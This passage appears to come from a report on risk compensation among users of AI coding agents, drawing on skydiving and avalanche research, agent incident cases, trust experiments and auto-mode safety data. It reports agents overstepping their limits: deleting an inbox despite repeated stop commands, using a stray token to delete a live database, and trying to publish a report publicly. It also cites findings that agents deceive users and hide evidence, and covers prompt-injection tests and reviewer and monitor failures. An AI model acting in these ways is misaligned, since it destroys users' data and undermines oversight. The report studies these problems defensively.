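| Deaths on landing under an open parachute | 20 | 52 |
| All skydiving deaths | 128 | 143 |
| Jumpers recorded as saved by a Cypres | 9 | 61 |

Deaths in free fall dropped by 26, while deaths during landing rose by 32. Napier and colleagues conclude that skydivers who felt safer in free fall took more risks near the ground, such as making fast, low turns before landing.

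Napier and colleagues' evidence is thin. The total number of deaths was not very stable, ranging from 23 to 46 a year between 1989 and 1998, and they did not adjust it for the number of jumps. They report a correlation of 0.45 between Cypres saves and landing deaths, but with only eight years of data, chance would produce one at least that strong about a quarter of the time. They acknowledge that a correlation doesn't prove a cause. Smaller, faster parachutes were also becoming popular, and these could have caused more landing deaths even without the Cypres.

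Their figures allow a more direct test. If skydivers relied on the device, they should have reached a dangerous height without an open parachute more often. Adding the saves to the deaths in free fall gives 49 such cases in the first four years and 75 in the next four. Compensation could explain this increase of about half, but so could more jumps, or devices that fired just before the skydiver would have pulled the handle.

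Later figures rule out the strong version of the theory. The United States Parachute Association's *How Safe is Skydiving?* gives yearly deaths and estimated jumps since 2004. At least 90% of experienced American skydivers now carry an automatic opener.

| | Deaths | Jumps | Deaths per 100,000 jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2008 | 117 | 12.8 million | 0.91 |
| 2021–2025 | 65 | 18.5 million | 0.35 |

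The nine deaths in 2024 were the fewest since records began in 1961, and the rate was 0.23 per 100,000 jumps. In 2025 there were 16 deaths and the rate doubled to 0.46, so single years are a poor guide. Over five years, however, the rate was more than 60% lower than in the earlier period. The number of deaths also fell, so people did not offset the lower rate by jumping more often. Wilde argued that road users had offset a lower rate by travelling further.

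Landing deaths also did not keep rising to replace the others. *A Positive Direction*, Crouch's review of the ten deaths in 2021, attributes 34% of deaths over the previous 20 years to landing problems. That is about seven a year, compared with 18 in 1998. By 2021, six years had passed without a death from failing to open a parachute. Crouch credits the decline in deaths to better equipment, training and safety culture, so the automatic opener accounts for only part of it.

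Partial compensation is still possible. Skydivers continue to die attempting fast landings under fully working parachutes, and some might land more cautiously if free fall still frightened them. But people also enjoy fast landings for their own sake, and the death figures don't distinguish between the two motives.

### Skilled enough to try

Skill and experience can also increase risk-taking, even without new protection. In Brunner and colleagues' study, advanced and expert skiers went about 8 km/h faster than beginners and intermediates, a much larger difference than the one between skiers with and without helmets. Better skiers can control higher speeds, so they were not necessarily in more danger, but hitting a tree at a higher speed does more damage regardless of skill.

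Crouch describes a pattern among skydivers who died while deliberately turning low to land fast. Many were men with 1,000 jumps or fewer who had quickly moved to small, fast parachutes and had little training in such landings. They were experienced enough to attempt the manoeuvre but not to do it reliably. Accident reports often described them as cautious. They and the people watching them may have learned little from a few hundred safe landings under a slower parachute about how they would handle a faster one. However, we can't tell how dangerous this stage of experience is without knowing how many similar skydivers made these turns and survived.

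### Familiar slopes and avalanches

People who ski outside resorts must judge for themselves whether a slope might avalanche. When they return to a slope, they have no extra protection, only the memory that it didn't avalanche last time. This makes their situation the closest parallel in sport to using AI agents without incident. In *Heuristic Traps in Recreational Avalanche Accidents* (2004), Ian McCammon examined 715 American accidents from 1972 to 2003 and counted the signs of danger that each group had faced, such as recent avalanches nearby or heavy new snow.

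Groups on familiar slopes exposed themselves to more avalanche hazards than groups on unfamiliar ones. People with advanced avalanche training accepted about as much hazard on familiar slopes as people with little or no training. McCammon interpreted this as a mental shortcut in which people relied on their past experience of a place instead of assessing the snow again.

It is hard to learn from experience in avalanche terrain because most bad decisions do no harm. Suppose that some skiers keep choosing slopes that an expert would avoid, and that one in 50 of their descents sets off an avalanche. After 20 descents each, two out of three of these skiers will have had no avalanche. Their records will look the same as those of skiers who chose safe slopes, and they will probably have enjoyed better snow. A slope that nearly gave way usually looks the same afterwards as a stable one, so skiers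 don't learn from their near misses either, and the first clear sign that they chose badly may be a fatal avalanche.

The snow also changes with every storm. A skier who has crossed a slope safely 30 times knows its shape and escape routes well, but may know almost nothing about the snow that fell last night. Similarly, a coding agent's clean record becomes weaker evidence that it is safe when the vendor replaces the model.

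### The missing uneventful trips

McCammon's records contain only trips that ended in an accident, which could make people look reckless when they were not. In the following invented example, two groups of skiers go out equally often on dangerous days. The only difference is that the first group's local knowledge helps it avoid accidents when there are few warning signs.

| | Familiar slopes | Unfamiliar slopes |
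|---|---|---|
| Trips with few warning signs | 900 | 900 |
| Accidents on those trips | 1 | 9 |
| Trips with many warning signs | 100 | 100 |
| Accidents on those trips | 5 | 5 |
| Share of accidents with many warning signs | 83% | 36% |

Both groups took the same chances, and the skiers on familiar slopes had fewer than half as many accidents. A researcher who saw only the accidents would wrongly conclude that familiarity made people ignore warnings. McCammon's finding may still be correct, but accident records alone can't show that it is.

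In *Rethinking the heuristic traps paradigm in avalanche education*, Johnson, Mannberg and colleagues (2020) raise the lack of data on uneventful trips and question how much weight avalanche courses should give to McCammon's ideas. Surveys avoid the data problem by asking people about slopes they have not yet skied. Furman, Shooter and Schumann (2010) asked skiers to rate how likely they would be to ski a series of imaginary slopes. Their answers depended on the avalanche forecast and on some of the social and mental cues McCammon described. However, skiers risk nothing by answering a questionnaire, and they may choose differently when they are with friends above untouched snow.

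Software can log AI agent sessions in which nothing went wrong as well as those that ended badly. Researchers could compare how much risk users took in each kind of session, which McCammon's data did not allow.

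## Does a visible failure make users more careful again?

A visible failure probably makes users more careful again, at least for a while, if it happens to them. In experiments, people trust an automated system less as soon as they see it fail. One programmer who lost a database to an agent added several safeguards afterward. There is little sign that knowing about other people's losses has the same effect. In one survey, developers who knew of incidents or bad practices involving agents were less careful about approving actions than those who didn't.

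### Summer Yue's inbox

Yue, the alignment researcher at Meta whose agent deleted her email, had used OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, for weeks without trouble to sort what she called her toy inbox. In February 2026 she started using it on her real inbox too. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), she says she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to".

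The real inbox was large enough to fill the agent's context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The software compressed the conversation to make room and lost Yue's instruction to wait. The agent began deleting email in bulk. Yue saw this on her phone and told it three times to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, but it continued until she ran to the computer and shut it down. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that hundreds of emails were lost, while Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, says the agent deleted the entire inbox.

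Yue called it a rookie mistake and wrote that she "got overconfident because this workflow had been working" for weeks. Few users have so directly blamed their overconfidence on earlier success. She may have been right to trust the workflow with small inboxes, but if a small inbox never filled the context window, those successes couldn't have revealed this fault.

She was still being careful. She had deleted all the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive, and had later told it to wait for approval. But she had given it access to important email, and the only safeguard was her instruction to wait, given in the conversation.

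Afterwards the agent apologised, promised it wouldn't happen again and saved a rule to get explicit approval before acting. That rule works only if the agent follows it, whereas read-only access would have made deletion impossible. Neither Windows Central nor Goldman reports what Yue herself changed.

### Alexey Grigorev's database

Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online community that teaches data engineering, lost a live database while Claude Code was helping him set up a second website. He was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases and records what it has created in a file. He describes the accident in *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview published by Rootly, a company that sells software for handling outages.

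Grigorev had widened the agent's access by running it in bypass mode and having it build the new site in the same Terraform project as the live one. He combined the two sites to save money, against Claude's advice to keep them separate.

The agent planned to create about a hundred items, but Grigorev expected five or six. It started creating them before he could react, and he then stopped it. He realised that Terraform's record of the live site was still on his old laptop. He told the agent to delete only the new items, leave the live site alone and show him a list first. But when he copied the record across, he didn't notice the agent unpack it into its working folder. The agent then suggested deleting everything with a single command instead of item by item. Grigorev agreed, and the command destroyed the live database and its automatic backups.

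The early scare made him more careful, but he relaxed again within the same piece of work. He believed the command could affect only the new items, so he might have approved it even if a permission prompt had appeared.

Amazon, which hosted the database, had kept a hidden copy and made it available about a day later. Grigorev then turned on deletion protection, set up a nightly backup in a separate place and moved the new site into its own Terraform project. These measures limit what a mistake can destroy even when he isn't paying attention. He didn't want to give up agents, because they save him so much time.

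A clean record matters less in his story than in Yue's. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". But in the interview he mainly describes confidence in his own knowledge of Terraform, which he teaches, and says he is probably still overconfident about it.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging (test) environment of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent ran into a problem with its credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live database and its backups.

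Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. PocketOS had to work from a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data two days later. Railway confirmed the recovery to Live Science.

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote that the company had used the best model on sale and configured explicit safety rules. He therefore seems to have trusted the agent at least partly because of the product's reputation and those rules, and he doesn't mention months of safe use. He also doesn't seem to have widened the agent's access on purpose. The agent could read a file containing a powerful token, and Railway's system accepted the deletion without requiring confirmation.

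Afterwards, Crane called on the industry to provide stricter confirmations, tokens with narrower permissions and better backups. Neither publication reports what he changed at PocketOS. The case is weak evidence about how a clean record affects users' caution, but it shows that an agent can have much wider access than its owner intended.

### What these cases leave out

These three cases became news because something went wrong. Like the avalanche accident records, they leave out uneventful occasions, so they can't show how often overconfidence leads to harm. People's explanations after a disaster may also misrepresent what they were thinking beforehand. If the real inbox had been smaller, Yue might have remembered the same decision as a sensible next step after a successful trial.

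Grigorev's response may not be typical, because a programmer who has fixed the problem may be more willing to give an interview than one who restored the data and changed nothing.

### How trust falls and recovers

Experiments avoid this kind of selection because researchers decide who sees a failure. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) and Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people quickly lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, a 2026 study of AI systems that correct human advisers, builds on the same idea that people reassess their trust after a failure.

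People can regain trust quickly too. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), participants rated their trust in a robot as it succeeded at a task, failed, and then showed a sad face and apologised. Their average rating before the first task was 65.3.

| | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
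| After apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |

Trust ratings recovered 44% of the loss after the first apology and 38% after the second, though some of this recovery may have come from time passing. After two failures, trust ended only about four points below where it had started.

Apologies don't work indefinitely. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations. It also describes an experiment with repeated failures in which none of them restored trust to its original level. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites evidence that people lose more trust when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler attempts at repair. If OpenClaw deletes Yue's email again, its promise could make the loss of trust greater.

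An apology is also poor evidence that a system has become safer. Laplace's rule, which gave the best estimate of risk after a clean record, also covers records with failures. After k incidents in n sessions, the estimated chance of an incident in the next session is

(k + 1)/(n + 2)

After 500 clean sessions, the estimated chance that the next one goes wrong is 1/502, or about 0.2%. If session 501 goes wrong, the estimate doubles to 2/503, or about 0.4%, and returns to 0.2% only after roughly another 500 clean sessions. A user who feels reassured after a few good days has relaxed too soon, unless something else has changed. Grigorev's safeguards justify some confidence straight away because they reduce the damage the next mistake can do.

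These experiments measured trust, not how much risk people accepted. A user can trust an agent less and still give it the same permissions because checking its work takes too long. To find out whether people accept less risk after a failure, researchers would need to record users' permissions and approvals for some months before and after it.

### Knowing about other people's incidents

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review, though hearing about an incident is different from losing one's own data. Of 201 developers, 147 knew of at least one security or privacy incident or concerning practice involving agents. Of these, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported no incidents or concerns. After adjusting for how often and how long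 respondents had used agents, and for how they joined the survey, the odds of doing so were 2.76 times as high in the group that knew of problems (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78).

Wu and colleagues' results don't show that knowing about incidents makes people careless. Developers who use agents heavily hear about more problems and also face more prompts. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents, but not for the number of prompts or work pressure. They also suggest that some developers who know the risks may pay less attention to approvals because they watch the agent as it works.

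Careless approval could also come first, since people who approve actions without looking may run into more problems. The "concerning practices" in the survey included agents writing passwords directly into code, which developers might have seen in their own projects. The survey also can't show whether the developers who knew of incidents would have been even less careful without that knowledge.

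Still, the result is not evidence that publicity alone will make people read prompts. Most respondents were already very or extremely concerned about leaked secrets and unsafe commands. Those who were more concerned were more likely to have some privacy habits, such as removing sensitive details before asking an agent for help, but they did not use more safeguards.

The checks developers wanted were more closely related to problems they had dealt with themselves. Of those who said they had intervened because an agent took too much time or money, 63% wanted it to check in when it went over the expected time or cost, compared with 20% of other developers. Of those who had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task, 66% wanted it to ask about ambiguous instructions, compared with 40% of the others. Wu and colleagues found no such link for risky commands.

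One reported loss among an unknown number of sessions barely changes the estimated risk of using agents, so a reader can reasonably keep the same overall opinion of them. But the report may reveal a weakness in the reader's own setup. For example, anyone who keeps backups on the same volume as a live database has good reason to move them after reading about PocketOS.

### How much harm do users see?

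Users can't respond to a failure they haven't noticed, and the worst failures may be among the hardest to notice. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (*Babysitting AI Agents*, 2026) identified 23 kinds of failure from online posts and asked 73 experienced users about them. Participants considered the most severe kinds the hardest to notice. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who only thought it could happen. Experience may teach people what to look for, but anyone who had experienced a failure without noticing it would have said it hadn't happened to them.

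Public records cover only part of the harm. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, catalogues cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in June 2026, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gave the same number later that summer.

Eighteen of the 44 incidents came from METR's own tests, 24 from documents published by Anthropic and OpenAI, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. The catalogue therefore depends heavily on what developers notice and choose to publish, and it isn't designed to count losses like Yue's. METR says it can't rule out that companies missed or didn't report much more severe incidents.

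In five of the 44 incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from their logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But in October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

The number of incidents inside companies seems to be far larger. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to people familiar with the work. This figure can't be compared directly with METR's 44, because it includes failed attempts and tests that deliberately provoke bad behaviour. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Even so, users who judge agents by published failures see a small and unrepresentative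 selection.

Publishing more incident reports would help only if they contained enough detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that existing reporting relies largely on public information. It leaves out sensitive records, such as the agent's reasoning or browsing history, that could help explain what went wrong.

Some harm starts with the permission settings themselves. The file where Claude Code saves allow-rules also keeps any password or access key in the approved commands. According to a November 2026 entry in the AI Incident Database, researchers found 31,088 different secrets in such files in public code repositories, and 5,343 of them still worked. Many of the people affected may not have noticed anything wrong, so they would have had no reason to become more careful.

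## Do safeguards for agents invite more risk-taking, and what would keep trust accurate?

Safeguards for agents probably do lead some users to take more risks, but nobody has shown that the extra risk cancels the protection. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than people did, so users would have to become several times more reckless to cancel the gain. There is much less evidence on how to keep trust accurate. Most proposed measures are untested on agent users. In one experiment, letting users write their own rules in advance gave weaker protection than asking them about every action.

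### Do the conditions for risk compensation hold?

According to Hedlund's four conditions, people are likely to compensate for a safety measure by taking more risk if they notice it, it affects them, they have a motive to change their behavior, and they are free to do so. Agent users nearly always have a motive because skipping checks saves time. They are usually free to change their habits unless an employer fixes the settings.

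Whether people notice a safeguard depends on their history with it. Someone used to manual approval will notice auto mode, because the prompts that interrupted them all day disappear. But someone who first used Claude Code after auto mode became the default never saw that change, so if they take large risks, they aren't responding to a new protection. Codex users may also never think about their sandbox, since it is on by default. People may not notice an undo function until they first need it.

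There are some signs that users respond to safeguards. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 82.2% grant permissions more readily in an isolated environment, and 55.1% do so when safeguards limit risky actions. Three of the 18 interviewees also paid less attention to permission requests in a controlled environment. Anthropic reports that auto mode lets Claude work longer without interruption, and that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted it ship about 25% more pull requests.

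None of this shows net harm. A sandboxed command can usually do less damage, so a sensible person would approve it more readily. If a sandbox cuts the average damage by nine tenths and the user then misses twice as many harmful actions, expected harm still falls by 80%. (The sum comes out differently for harms the sandbox doesn't prevent, such as a leak through an internet connection the user has allowed.)

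The extra pull requests bring benefits as well as risk. Auto mode may not have caused them, since teams that adopt it early may have been speeding up anyway.

### How much extra risk could auto mode absorb?

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (11%), and the testers missed 910. If people who switch to auto mode expose themselves to more danger, the gain disappears when

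116 × increase in exposure = 910

which means an increase of about 7.8 times. Exposure here covers both the number of dangerous commands and the damage each could do, so twice as many commands with four times the damage would be enough. If the 25% rise in pull requests meant 25% more exposure, the classifier's misses would rise from 116 to 145. That would offset less than 4% of the gain.

The 7.8 figure applies only to that set of commands and to people who review as poorly as the testers did. The classifier did worse on real overeager actions, missing 17% of them. The table shows how far exposure could rise before auto mode became the worse choice.

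| Share of dangerous actions stopped before the switch | If the classifier misses 11% | If the classifier misses 17% |
|---|---|---|
| None (bypass mode) | 9.1 times | 5.9 times |
| 13.6% (the testers' average) | 7.8 times | 5.1 times |
| 50% | 4.5 times | 2.9 times |
| 90% | Already worse | Already worse |

Users of bypass mode therefore have the most to gain, and very careful reviewers lose protection even if they change nothing else.

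Asking an ordinary user to approve everything the classifier lets through would add little protection. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

Anthropic examined real overeager actions that the classifier had failed to catch. In most of them, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it, for example because the user had approved something similar earlier. A careless approval can therefore also weaken a later automated check.

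Auto mode has also done well against deliberate attacks. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. If all 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate below about 0.4%, but with only 72 different scenarios, 4% is a safer bound. The classifier can't account for much of this result, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode.

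### What happened in real sessions?

Anthropic also looked at real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

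We can't calculate a rate for all use from these percentages, because Anthropic hasn't said what share of sessions it flagged in each mode. The following example uses the two real percentages, but its other numbers are hypothetical.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |
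| Share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.072% |

Here auto mode looks much safer among flagged sessions but is slightly more dangerous overall. With equal flagging rates, it would be safer on both measures. The comparison also leaves out harm that the safety systems didn't flag, and covers only accounts that agreed to share their data.

People may also use the two modes for different work. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. If they follow that advice, manual sessions will contain more of the work that could cause serious harm, regardless of which mode protects better.

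Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on those plans the next week, and that administrators of Enterprise accounts would get notice before their default changed. The published safety data come only from Claude Code, so they are weaker evidence about the safety of agents that handle someone's email or shopping.

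### Could cheap undo make agents more reckless?

Developers may let agents take more risks if mistakes are easy to undo. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, call this a moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when others bear some of the consequences. An agent has to estimate whether an action matches what the user wants, and ask if it isn't confident enough. Because questions annoy users, developers who can rely on easy recovery may let the agent act on less confidence, so it guesses wrong more often. The developer gets a smoother product, while others pay for the computing and bear the remaining risk.

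The danger is greatest if the lower standard also applies to actions that nobody can undo. Suppose an agent makes 100 reversible mistakes a year at $100 each and one irreversible mistake costing $10,000, for a total of $20,000. An undo function that cuts the cost of each reversible mistake to $5 lowers the total to $10,500. If the developer then relaxes the agent's standard and the number of both kinds of mistakes doubles, the total rises to $21,000, more than it was without the undo function. If only the number of reversible mistakes doubles, the total is $11,000 and most of the savings remain.

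Bhatia and Neuman therefore want the required confidence to depend mainly on whether an action is reversible. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also recommends identifying irreversible side effects before enabling a change to an agent, and controlling those effects more strictly. But Bhatia and Neuman present the moral hazard as a hypothesis they haven't measured, and they still support building recovery functions.

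### Planting errors and rotating reviewers

Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to test screeners and keep them alert. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest doing the same with agents by planting known errors in their output. A reviewer who misses them could get a break, a different task or more training. Someone could test the agent in the same way, by asking it to summarise a file they have deleted and seeing whether it admits that it can't.

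Anthropic's experiment shows that planted commands can measure how well people review, but it didn't test whether planting them makes people review better. It might, because people miss fewer targets when targets are common (the prevalence effect). But the commands would probably have to be planted often. Four among 200 prompts a month is still only one in 50.

Individual scores would also be imprecise. At four tests a month, testing a user 20 times would take five months, and someone who caught ten of the 20 could have a true catch rate from about 27% to 73%. A company with 100 developers would collect 400 results in a month, enough to tell whether its review process works at all.

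Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the results to judge performance. People may also learn to spot the planted errors instead of real ones.

They also propose enforced breaks and moving reviewers between tasks, but report no trial of either with agent users. If rotation kept everyone as alert as Anthropic's testers were early in a session, it would reduce the late-session miss rate from 95% to 83%, or by about an eighth. That would be worthwhile if rotation were easy to arrange, but reviewers would still miss most problems. A separate proposal, to bar people from reviewing work when they benefit from its approval, might help more where the problem is deadline pressure rather than tiredness.

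### Asking less often

Another approach is to save people's attention for the actions that need it. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer checking some or all of 125 agent actions. In one version, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review until reliability falls to 20%. When this reviewer checked every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Checking only the riskiest 64% of actions reduced that to 42%, even though some dangerous actions went ahead unreviewed.

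An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. Under a policy that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, hiding it among 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. Under a policy that sent 26%, the attack always failed with fewer than about 100 harmless actions.

Turan assumed the reviewer's decline rather than measuring it, so the simulation shows only that asking less often can be safer, not that it is safer in practice. The 64% isn't a target for ordinary use, because two thirds of the 125 actions called for approval or blocking. Real reviewers also seem to catch much less from the start. If people catch only 17% when fresh, as Anthropic's testers did, there is less alertness to preserve.

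### Showing people something they can judge

Fewer prompts would help more if each gave the user something to assess. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, perhaps because a plan is easier to compare with what they wanted. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all the changes in one diff. This suits edits, which the user can reverse, better than commands that take effect immediately. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts state whether and how an action can be undone, with stronger warnings for actions that can't be undone.

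Neither group tested its suggestion, and more information doesn't guarantee more scrutiny. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skim or skip the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or the amount of text. An agent's plan can also mislead people. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do.

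A record of near misses could correct the impression that nothing ever goes wrong. At Anthropic, for example, when a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked the attempt. A user who saw only the finished job would think the session had gone without incident. Bhatia and Neuman propose permanently recording every rollback in the agent's history, as aviation safety programmes record near misses.

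Auto mode already records the actions it blocks, but the raw count would be misleading because most blocks would be false alarms. In Anthropic's test on internal traffic, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, an agent that takes 2,000 actions a month would trigger about eight false alarms a month. If one action in 5,000 is harmful, as in the earlier example, the classifier would correctly block fewer than one action every two months.

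The payroll company Gusto found a blocked action in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would produce the same figure in sessions of 26 harmless actions. Someone would have to sort real near misses from false alarms before users could learn much from the log. The log's wording would also matter, since near misses can reassure people.

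### Letting users write the rules

Users could also decide what an agent may do in advance, rather than in the middle of a task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 Americans who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in tasks such as handling email and arranging a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary, and seven were overreach, going beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action. In a second group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

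| | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when the user was asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Automated review | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| User-written rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

After adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the first difference remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control.

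The rules failed mainly because participants left most decisions for later, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked. Even for private data, where a "never" rule would have blocked only overreaching actions, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask".

It is unclear why people with rules approved more when asked. Writing a rule may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, which would be a form of compensation, but Yan's experiment can't show this. The group saw prompts only for categories they had marked "ask", so those prompts are not a random sample. Yan also added participants to this group after the random assignment, though the result was similar without them.

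Overreach wasn't always harmful, either. The most popular example was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome. The participants also risked nothing of their own, and the session took about 11 minutes.

Claude Code's auto mode can block actions itself, whereas the automated reviewer in this experiment referred them to the user. The reviewer referred all seven overreaching actions, and the user approved nearly half of them. Blocking everything it referred would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 necessary actions. Anthropic tries to reduce this kind of disruption by having the agent look for a safer route after a block.

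Yan suggests making rules narrower. For instance, after a user approves several messages to one person, the system could offer a rule that covers only that recipient. People might be willing to commit to such a rule, but the idea is untested, and the earlier approvals may have been careless.

### Matching permissions to the stakes and the model

Permissions could widen quickly for actions that are easy to reverse and slowly or never for those that aren't. Auto mode partly works this way. It lets the agent edit files within the project without a classifier check, because version control makes those edits easy to review. But the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside service. To send them, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command manually.

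Auto mode also suspends allow-rules that are broad enough to let the agent run almost anything, such as a rule covering every Python command. These rules return when the user switches to another mode. Someone who goes back to manual mode to be more careful may therefore be letting the agent run Python scripts without a prompt or a classifier check. Deleting the rules would be a better precaution than changing modes.

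A new model is a good reason to reconsider permissions, but resetting all of them would be impractical. By Taneja and Weber's arithmetic, ruling out a 5% failure rate takes 59 clean approvals for each kind of action. For 20 kinds, that means at least 1,180 prompts, or about six months at 200 a month, by which time the vendor may well have replaced the model again. It makes more sense to reset only the permissions for actions that could cause lasting damage, and to have the vendor test each new model on the other actions and publish the results.
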